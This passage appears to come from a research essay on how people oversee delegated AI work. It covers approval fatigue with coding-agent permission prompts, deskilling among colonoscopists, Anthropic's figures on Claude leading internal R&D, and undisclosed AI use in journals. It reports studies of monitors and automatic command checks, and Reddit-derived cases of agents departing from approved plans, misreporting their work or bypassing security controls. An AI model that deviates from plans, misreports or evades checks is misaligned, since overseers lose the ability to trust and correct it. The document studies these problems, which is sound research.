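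The argument is that people pay less attention to each request for approval, lose track of what the system is doing, and lose the skill to do the work themselves. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with another. A rested expert may have no idea what an agent did overnight, and someone who has followed every step may be too tired to object.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies often train models on human feedback, so if tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, models could learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would weaken review further. This is a hypothesis, and they offer no experiment that shows it happening.

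### Approval fatigue

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code can ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, and an attentive user would approve nearly all of them, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness.

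Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Fatigue could explain the drop, but testers who click quickly also see more requests, so those in the later group may have been less careful from the start. The early figure is more worrying, since about 83% approved the dangerous command before they were likely to be very tired. Some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Anthropic also had a reason to publish low figures for human review, because it was replacing these requests with an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands.

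Carefully reviewing the finished work doesn't ensure that a person has also checked the agent's actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. These actions included reading files that contain passwords and running commands that delete data. The share among the other developers was 67%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. An agent's actions may leave no trace in the code, so a developer can honestly sign off on a careful code review without having examined them.

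Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. These figures are self-reported, and they don't show that hearing about incidents makes anyone careless.

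### Losing track of the work

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening in a system and understanding what it implies. People gain it by doing a task themselves, but a supervisor has to reconstruct it from records. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly output had grown from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000. Reading even 10,000 lines in a 40-hour week would mean reading 250 lines an hour and doing no other work.

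The same paper describes a study by Balepur and colleagues in which coding agents helped people complete a first task but left them with a poorer understanding of the code. They lost most of their initial advantage when they later had to extend the program without the agent. The insulation analyst could have a similar problem if the ministry asked for the savings in rented homes only.

Experienced developers cope by taking shortcuts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that they often read the agent's plan instead of its code, assuming the agent followed the plan. If the plan looks good, they expect a good result. They also rely on passing tests.

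A user who reads only an agent's plan and final report could miss that the agent departed from the plan or misreported what it did. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents for cases in which an agent carried out a task in a way the user hadn't expected. They found 6,623 such cases and sorted them into 23 types, a taxonomy they call MANDATE. In 11.5% of the cases, the agent departed from the expected course, for example from a plan the user had approved. In another 10.3%, it misreported what it had done. These are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often agents do either.

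Mittal and colleagues then asked 73 experienced users to rate descriptions of these failures. Across the 23 types, the more serious a failure seemed, the harder people expected it to be to notice (a correlation of −0.61). For example, users rated bypassing a security control as severe and hard to catch, and needless questions from the agent as trivial. These ratings are opinions about written scenarios and don't measure what people actually detect.

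*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) measured how well 36 participants found defects while supervising agents on several tasks. The participants ran tests and looked at what the agent had made, but none of these checks could have revealed a hidden fault, and they sometimes misread the results. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a great deal. The insulation analyst could likewise spend an hour comparing the draft with the table, feel reassured, and learn nothing about the studies the search had missed.

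### Losing the skill

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. The centres then used the software on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

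The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they began using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men, but the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that other changes in the patients, the season or a trend over time could still explain the fall.

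A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
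|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' performance returned to its original level once the AI was removed, so they had neither lost nor gained skill.

For experienced doctors, the Norwegian data are hard to reconcile with a loss as large as the one in the Polish study. But the studies measured different things. The Norwegian count left out the smallest polyps, which are probably the easiest to miss. The Polish doctors were also still using AI on other days and may have got used to waiting for a signal. The experienced Norwegians had gained nothing from the software, so they had less reason to depend on it. I think the evidence supports concern about skill loss in people who continue to rely on AI, but not a general rule that a few months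 of AI use makes experts worse.

### When AI support makes people better or worse

A reviewer who is alert, informed and skilled may still defer to a wrong answer. The trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested this in 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the doctors.

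Doctors who received only unaltered AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. The doctors were free to ignore the AI, but about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. Flawed advice was worse than none in another study, of 223 health professionals. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that correct AI advice made accurate decisions much more likely, while wrong advice lowered accuracy below what people achieved unaided.

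Doctors can also fail to use good advice. A 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* randomly assigned 50 doctors to work with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, and those without it scored 74%. The model by itself scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so most of the benefit was lost when a doctor was in charge of the answer.

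People with AI support sometimes clearly outperform people alone. In the Danish trial *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of patients when they used AI and in 46.6% when they didn't. The mammography trial MASAI also found more cancers with AI support. Experience doesn't explain who benefits, since the gain was significant only among experts in Denmark and only among less experienced doctors in Norway.

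A better explanation is how easily the doctor can check the suggestion. Colonoscopy software marks a spot on the screen, and the doctor looks at it and decides. Mammography software can mark a suspicious area in the same way. The doctor is already examining the image in both cases, so a false alarm takes little time to dismiss. The Danish doctors did not remove significantly more tissue that turned out to be harmless. But to check a diagnosis that comes with several paragraphs of plausible reasoning, a doctor has to work through the case again. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

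The pooled estimate in the insulation report is more like the diagnosis. The analyst could check the figures behind it more easily if the system highlighted the sentence in each study that a figure came from, because comparing a figure with its source sentence takes seconds.

The Danish trial compared the average results of doctors with and without good software, while the Pakistani trial tested what happened when the advice was wrong. Someone can do better with AI on average and still be bad at catching its mistakes. An organisation may reasonably accept this if it cares about the average, but it can't treat the person's signature as evidence that someone would have caught a serious error.

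### Many small approvals or a few large ones

Dividing work into small steps gives people more chances to object, but also more requests to click through. Claude Code users refuse only 3% of permission requests, but Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. People may read plans more carefully because there are fewer of them and they show where the work is going. But a plan also contains more to disagree with, so the higher rejection rate doesn't prove that people catch more mistakes.

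*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested the effect of the number of approvals more directly. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group was asked to approve every action. In another, a model let eight harmless actions through and participants decided on the rest. A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

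| Arrangement | Average requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when the system asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Model filters out harmless actions | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| User's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

Fewer requests did not lead to better decisions. Comparing the first two groups is particularly useful because both saw all seven unrequested actions, and removing the harmless requests didn't make people more careful. The group that wrote rules did worst, mainly because they chose "ask" for 81% of their rules and then approved most of the assistant's requests. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel protected, but Yan didn't test that.

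The study took only about 11 minutes, and 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone. Some participants joined after the random assignment had ended, and all of them were in the group with rules. Some unrequested actions were also welcome. For example, almost everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that cutting the number of approvals is enough by itself.

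Experienced users say they want something between these extremes. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 coding-agent users, of whom 11 preferred the agent to check in at important milestones and two preferred it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. In the MANDATE data, complaints about agents that took a consequential step without asking were more than three times as common as complaints about agents that asked too often, but people may not bother to post about an unnecessary question. Larger pieces of work are also hard to review, and 55% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues had difficulty with large changes or changes spread over many files.

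None of these studies compared how people review the same work in small pieces and in large ones. For now, the evidence favours having people review plans and consequential decisions, in pieces they can understand, and leaving routine commands to an automatic check.

Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, argue that the size of the task is only part of what matters. They propose recording each episode of delegation as a trace with three elements:

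D = ⟨s, o, r⟩

Here *s* is the scope of what the person delegated and how central it was to the outcome, *o* is the checking they did afterwards, and *r* is recovery, or whether they noticed a problem and took back control. Someone who delegates broadly but recovers in time may oversee the work better than someone who delegates narrowly and never really inspects the result.

Suppose a second analyst asks the AI for the entire insulation report at once, compares the estimated saving with energy bills, finds the missing homes and has the calculation redone before the ministry sees it. This analyst delegates more in a single request than the first, who gave four separate approvals, but does more to control the result. Someone who judged control by the number of steps approved would conclude the opposite.

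The idea is plausible but untested. Chiatti and colleagues only asked 56 people, mostly computer science students, what they would delegate after seeing AI answers to questions about videos. Over 392 trials, participants said they would use the AI but verify its work 59% of the time and delegate fully 12% of the time. They became more willing to delegate as the session went on, although their stated trust did not rise in the same way. The study does not show what they would actually have checked.

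Recovery also depends on noticing the problem in time. The users in the MANDATE study expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice. The second analyst can correct a draft, but can't restore a grant programme that the ministry has already cancelled.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt agents more often. The interruptions are an encouraging sign that people may be learning to supervise in this way, but they don't show how many problems users miss. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt fast enough, because the agents keep changing and authorising a sequence of actions demands more than judging a page of search results.

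### Remedies that researchers have tested

Making an agent's work easier to inspect has had disappointing results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. With the usual list of steps and summaries, they missed small errors that had a large effect on the answer. A new interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not make them more accurate. That added confidence could make review worse if it leads someone to sign off on a wrong result. Explanations of AI decisions have a similarly mixed record in medicine, where they can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

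Showing people exactly what changed looks more promising. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected diffs, which show each added or deleted line, were less likely to approve four kinds of risky action without checking them. But careful people may be more inclined to read diffs in the first place. In *Looks Fine to Me*, a visible failure could prompt people to look more closely, although the effect didn't always last.

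**Deliberate friction** makes people think before they approve. For example, the analyst might have to write down how much they expect insulation to save before seeing the pooled estimate, so that a surprising figure would stand out. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this and cite early evidence that users may dislike designs that reduce overreliance on AI. That could discourage companies from offering them. They haven't tested their proposals, which also include breaks and rewards for careful review.

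**Rotation** between work with and without AI is supposed to preserve skills. The Polish centres were already alternating, and their doctors' detection rate on days without AI still fell. Because every doctor alternated, we can't tell whether the loss would have been larger without rotation. But the result suggests that switching the software off on some days may not be enough, and that people may also need training or feedback on how they perform without it.

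**Automatic checks** have the largest measured effect. Anthropic's system blocked 89% of dangerous commands. The safety company Apollo Research attacked the system with examples designed to fool it, and improvements based on the results reduced the share it missed from 12% to 7%. These checks work because people can describe in advance what makes a command dangerous. They do part of the review instead of improving the reviewer's judgement, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

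Reviewing samples leaves more time for each item, but, as with the lawyer's contract summaries, a clean sample can't rule out a rare error that would do serious harm.

**Planted errors** test whether a reviewer catches mistakes. Anthropic's experiment used one to measure attention, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest that organisations plant them routinely and offer a break or retraining to anyone who misses too many. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the results. None of these studies measured whether planting errors makes people more careful. In the insulation project, a colleague could remove two well-known studies from the list of forty before the analyst sees it. If the analyst approved the list anyway, the approval would be weak evidence that the search was complete.

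## How much work is delegated in practice, and in what size of task

Weak review does more damage as people delegate larger tasks, and the tasks people delegate at AI companies are growing quickly. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which uses Claude to develop the next version of Claude, but outsiders can check few of these figures. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

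### How much AI research Claude leads

The research group Epoch AI designed the scale that Anthropic uses. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) takes its name from a US database of the tasks in about 1,000 jobs. It lists more than sixty tasks in AI research and development and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5. The upper ratings are easier to tell apart with an example, here the literature search for the insulation report:

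| Rating | Division of work | The insulation search at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 2, assists | AI speeds up parts of the task; the person drives and reviews everything | The analyst searches, and AI suggests extra terms |
| 3, collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; the person makes the calls and joins the pieces | The analyst picks the terms and databases, and AI runs the search |
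| 4, leads | AI completes most of the task from a general request; the person supervises, corrects and approves | AI finds "the relevant studies", and the analyst approves forty titles |
| 5, autonomous | AI completes the task with little or no human involvement | AI adds new studies every month, and nobody looks at the list |

Anthropic applied the scale to itself in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the rating.

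By this method, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. It did none of the work fully autonomously. More than 90% of the work was rated "collaborates" or higher.

People may have changed how they work more gradually than the jump from under 1% to 26% suggests. A task counts only once it reaches 4, so many tasks could have moved closer to 4 for months without affecting the figure. In August, roughly two thirds of the work was still at 3, so another modest change could raise the share steeply again.

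A count of the kinds of task Claude leads also doesn't measure how long those tasks take or how much they matter. Suppose Claude leads 26 of 100 kinds of task, and those 26 are quick jobs, such as checking whether a training run has crashed. They might take up 5% of everyone's time and matter even less to how the next model turns out.

Anthropic's models also supplied the evidence about their own contribution and rated that contribution. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective". A Claude model that gives Claude too much credit would inflate the 26%, although the rise since February could still be real. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor figures like this one.

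Under the definition of "leads", AI can lead a task that a person chose, as it did in the insulation search, and the person still approves the result. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes the step from "collaborates" to "leads" as one in which AI makes more of the consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take, but the definition doesn't require this. The 26% figure shows how much of the work puts staff in roughly the analyst's position, approving something they mostly didn't make.

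METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, used internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. This supports the claim that Claude does a substantial part of the work, but METR measured speed, which is weak evidence of who made the decisions.

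### Code and decisions

Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's code. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80% of the code that engineers merged into the company's codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In its October 2026 securities filing, the company put Claude's share of code contributions in September at over 90%.

These percentages depend on what counts as code. For the earlier period, The Decoder gives over 80% for production code and over 90% when scripts and experimental code are included. The percentages are also easy to misread. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) corrects a widely shared post that presented the share of code as a share of engineers.

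The percentage of code an AI writes is a poor measure of how many decisions it makes. An engineer might spend a morning working out how a program should store its data, then have Claude write all 500 lines. Another might ask for "something faster" and accept whatever Claude produces. In both cases, Claude wrote 100% of the code. Anthropic says that in engineering, people still supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method, and that Claude remains much weaker at choosing goals.

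The amount of code reveals more. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, considers what such growth implies about the rest of an engineer's work. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time coding and half on everything else, such as planning and review. If every line still needed the same amount of that other work, output could only double, even if coding took no time at all:

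maximum growth in output = 1 ÷ share of time spent on other work = 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2

An eightfold rise therefore means that each line gets at most a quarter of the planning and review time it used to get. The securities filing reports a third-quarter figure more than 45 times the 2024 level. On the same assumption, each line would get less than a twentieth of that earlier time.

The half-and-half split is only an assumption, and Kwa notes that some colleagues disagree with the modelling. Some of the extra code also probably needs less thought. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, so much of that code might not exist without Claude. Still, engineers probably could not produce this much more code without delegating some of the planning or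 reviewing along with the typing.

Other programmers delegate much less, or at least less of their delegation is recorded. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* puts Claude Code's share of public commits on GitHub, a large site for sharing code, at 4.5%. This figure excludes other companies' tools and may miss commits that don't name Claude Code.

### Who decides during a session

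*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) comes closer to counting decisions. It used a model to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026. The model classed each decision as planning (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) or execution (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run), then attributed it to the user or to Claude.

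On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. A typical session had about four prompts, and Claude took around ten actions in response to each. Claude took about eight actions per prompt when users kept control of execution, and about 16 when it made most of the planning decisions.

So most users had not handed over the whole job. But the counts weight all decisions equally, and decisions are seldom equally important. Choosing search terms looks like execution, but in the insulation report it determined which studies the estimate included. An analyst could make nine out of ten planning decisions and still leave the most important choice to AI.

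The sessions also moved towards broader work over the seven months. Fixing broken code fell from 33% of sessions to 19%, while running and configuring software rose from 14% to 21%. Writing and data analysis doubled from about 10% to 20%. The estimated value of an average session, based on what a freelancer would charge, rose by 27%. These changes suggest that people were delegating larger tasks, although they could partly reflect new users with different jobs.

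Users with more expertise delegated more with each prompt. An expert's prompt led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice's. Expertise here means knowledge of the task, so an accountant who has never programmed can be an expert at a script for reconciling accounts. Experts also succeeded more often. This is mildly reassuring, since the largest requests tended to come from people better placed to judge the results. However, the model inferred expertise partly from how precisely users framed their instructions, and a precise instruction lets an agent do more before it needs further input.

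The study leaves out sessions that run without a person present, which make up a substantial share of activity. People make no decisions during those sessions, so including them would probably change the split of decisions between users and Claude considerably.

### Handing over whole tasks

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, covers a wider range of work. It distinguishes automation, where Claude completes a task with little input, from augmentation, where the user works on it with Claude. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reported that the first edition found 43% automation and 57% augmentation. Particle.news' *Anthropic Index Finds Enterprise AI Skewing Toward Automation, Intensifying Jobs Policy Debate* reports that by a later edition, the share of conversations in which users simply hand over a task had grown from 27% to 39%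 in eight months. Businesses that connect Claude to their own software delegated full tasks in about 77% of their traffic.

In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) counts a conversation as automated whether the user gives a single instruction, such as to translate a document, or also asks for some changes, such as making a drafted email more casual. The measure therefore can't distinguish someone who accepts the first draft from someone who sends it back three times.

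The June edition adds a rating from 1 to 5 for how much Claude decides by itself. Anthropic (2026) introduced such ratings in January by having Claude answer set questions about anonymised transcripts. For 26 of 31 kinds of output, Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office work. About two thirds of the overall difference arose because people delegated more of the same tasks.

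When people used AI to produce a blog post, the median conversation in chat or Cowork took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session contained a single prompt. The requests were similar, and the gap in autonomy between the products persisted when both used the same model, so the choice of tool seems to affect how finely people divide a task. An analyst who moves from a chat window to an agent may start delegating whole reports without deciding to trust AI more.

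AI systems can take on tasks that need far more than four prompts and forty actions. *When AI builds itself* cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 managed software tasks that take people 12 hours, up from four minutes for the best Claude model two years earlier. In one Anthropic experiment, agents worked for a combined 800 hours on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and the scoring method, and the agents designed every experiment. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best achievable result, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

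### From approving steps to interrupting

The Singapore Consensus noted that experienced users both approve more actions automatically and interrupt agents more often. In effect, they supervise a larger unit of work, watching the session instead of inspecting each action.

The two changes are partly linked, because a user who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing, whereas a user who has switched approvals off has to interrupt it. Interruptions would therefore be likely to rise even if users became no more watchful. Experienced users may also differ from beginners because people who dislike supervising agents may give up early.

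At the largest scale, people cannot approve each action. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August 2026. Software blocked about one action in 47,000. Other software flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority. Engineers also supervise their own agents, but for most of this activity the company relies on software to select what people see.

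### What professionals report

Outside software, much of the evidence is self-reported. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March. It found that 81% had tried chatbots in their research, mainly to write code and edit prose, but only 20% had adopted agents that write and run an analysis on their own. Most of these researchers were probably delegating pieces of a project at that time rather than the whole analysis. The 81% figure includes researchers who had tried a chatbot only once as well as those who used one daily.

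The June Economic Index also linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to their use of Claude. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. Estimates of what AI can already do were about ten percentage points lower among people with at least 15 years' experience than among those in their first year. These answers concern what AI could do, and a lawyer may believe that AI could draft a contract but never delegate the drafting to it. The sample is also far from typical, since about 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers.

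Self-reports can mislead even at AI companies. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that Claude let them produce four times as much, which Anthropic thinks is too high. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey on how staff use its models and considered it weak evidence because of its small sample, its wording and the difficulty of judging such effects.

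Usage records avoid some of these problems. Lawyers, managers and salespeople are among the fastest-growing groups of Claude Code users outside software, although Anthropic infers their occupations from the sessions. Three independent research groups, including teams at Stanford and Oxford, studied about 250,000 Claude conversations and found that more than half involved delegating consequential tasks, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026). This suggests that people delegate important work as well as chores, but a consequential task can still be a small part of a project.

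### Measuring one piece of work

All these records describe tasks, sessions or people. Cumulative delegation concerns a finished product, which may draw on dozens of sessions and several tools. The insulation report, with each of its four subtasks in a separate conversation, would score very differently under each measure:

| Measure | Likely result for the insulation report | What it would leave out |
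|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's scale | AI "leads" most of the subtasks | Whether the whole report deserves the same rating |
| Share of text, like the share of code | AI wrote most of the sentences | Who chose the forty studies |
| Planning and execution decisions | The analyst did much of the planning, and AI most of the execution | That the search terms could decide the answer |
| Automation share | Up to four automated conversations out of four | That all four belong to one report |

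The trends make the fifth view's second premise more plausible, since people are handing over larger tasks, including some of the choices they used to make between smaller ones. But the trends don't show how often someone signs a report in which AI made every important choice. Most of these measures, like the automation-debt formula, count activity without giving extra weight to the choices that determine the result.

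Anthropic's study of coding sessions could be a starting point, because it already attributes individual decisions. To apply its method to a report, someone would have to link every session that contributed to the report and ask, for each choice AI made, whether a reasonable alternative would have changed the conclusion. AI companies can't do this from their own logs alone, since the analyst may have used two companies' tools and pasted the results into a third program. The analyst or the ministry could do it if they kept the records.

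## Is delegated work disclosed, and can reviewers detect it?

Readers of a finished report rarely see its author's records, so they have to trust what the author declares or hope that a reviewer notices what the author left out. Most of the evidence on disclosure and detection comes from research papers, because journals ask for declarations and researchers can count them.

### How many authors declare AI use

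He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, searched 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, or about 0.1%, disclosed using AI to help with writing. The rate had risen to 0.43% by the first quarter of 2025, but they estimated that about 40 papers showed signs of AI for every one that disclosed it. About 70% of the 5,114 journals in their wider sample had an AI policy, nearly always requiring disclosure, yet AI-assisted writing grew about as fast in these journals as in the others. The policies may also have done little to increase disclosure, since two thirds of the 76 disclosures came from journals with a policy, which is close to those journals' share of the sample.

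Journals that ask authors directly at submission get more declarations. The BMJ Group made disclosure compulsory in April 2024. In *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues report that authors declared AI use for 1,431 of the next 25,114 manuscripts (5.7%). Of these declarations, 87% mentioned improving the writing and only 3% mentioned collecting or analysing data. The published version, *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (2026), contrasts the 5.7% with earlier studies that put AI use at 28% to 76%. Weaver and colleagues say that authors underreport AI use, citing a short BMJ item by Khan (2026) that probably describes this analysis. But the 5.7% isn't directly comparable with the earlier figures, because researchers who say in a survey that they use AI may not have used it on the manuscript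 they submitted.

The JAMA Network requires every author to answer a question about AI use. In *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues found that authors declared AI use in 2.7% of 82,829 submissions, with the share rising from 1.6% in September 2023 to 4.2% in May 2025. This is discouraging for supporters of null declarations, since few authors declared AI use even when they had to answer.

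The most useful comparison is between signs of AI use and disclosures in the same papers. In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran 7,251 articles from JAMA Network Open through a commercial detector. It flagged 195 as likely to contain more than 10% AI-generated text, and only six of these (3.1%) disclosed AI help with writing. Before ChatGPT, the detector had flagged between 0% and 2.2% of articles a month, presumably by mistake. If it wrongly flagged 1% of all the articles, about 70 of the 195 flags would be false. Even then, only about 5% of the remaining flagged articles would have disclosed AI use.

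| Study | Sample | Declared AI use | Signs of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and Bu | 75,172 published papers, 2023 to 2025 | 0.1% | About 40 papers for each declaration in early 2025 |
| Wolfrath and colleagues | 7,251 published articles, January 2022 to March 2025 | 0.2% | 2.7% overall, 11.3% in the last month |
| Perlis and colleagues | 82,829 submissions, September 2023 to May 2025 | 2.7% | Not measured |
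| AlFayyad and colleagues | 25,114 submissions, April to November 2024 | 5.7% | 28% to 76% in earlier studies |

There is less evidence from other professions. Few Linux kernel contributors followed the rule on tagging AI-assisted patches before the project dropped it. In 2023, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit proposed that lawyers certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a person had checked its output. It dropped the proposal the following year, so it collected no data on disclosure.

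### How much AI use there is to declare

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, give the highest estimate. They started with 379 words that became much more common after ChatGPT appeared, such as "delves" and "potential". If a fraction β of papers had AI help, the share q of papers containing a given word is:

q = (1 − β) × p_human + β × p_AI

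Here p_human and p_AI are the shares of unassisted and AI-assisted papers that contain the word. Holzwarth and colleagues measured q and estimated p_human by extending the trend from 2018 to 2022. They couldn't observe p_AI, but it can't exceed 1, which gives a minimum for β:

β ≥ (q − p_human) ÷ (1 − p_human)

In December 2025, for example, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", compared with the 33% expected from the earlier trend. At least 0.17 ÷ 0.67, or 25%, of abstracts therefore had AI help. Searching for any of a larger set of words brings p_AI close to 1, so the minimum comes close to the true value. By this method, 89% of full papers showed signs of AI help in December 2025, with a standard error of three percentage points. The standard error doesn't account for the possibility that people have adopted words that AI uses often, or learned to avoid them.

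The marker-word estimate for 2025 as a whole was 77%. A study described in NTU's *How Much of the Scientific Literature Is Generated by AI?* (2026) used the commercial detector Pangram and found an AI-written passage in only 12.4% of that year's biomedical papers. The samples differed, and the methods also count different things. A few sentences polished by AI can add a marker word without making any passage look AI-written.

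The gap between the 89% and He and Bu's 0.1% therefore doesn't show that almost every author broke the rules. The draft global standard would exempt polishing, as some journals already do, and He and Bu acknowledge that their method can't distinguish polishing from drafting either. The number of authors who hid something they had to declare is below the highest estimates, but nobody has measured it well. None of these methods can detect a delegated literature search or analysis if the author wrote up the result unaided.

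### Why authors stay silent

In *Why Authors Aren't Disclosing AI Use* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2026), Avi Staiman, who has trained more than 30,000 European researchers in using AI, says the main reason is fear that an editor or reviewer who dislikes AI will recommend rejection. Authors also face different rules at each journal, see little reward for the extra work, and know that publishers seldom check. Some don't notice that their word processor has used AI. One early-career researcher didn't report using AI for tasks they could have done themselves more slowly, and by that rule the insulation analyst would have nothing to declare.

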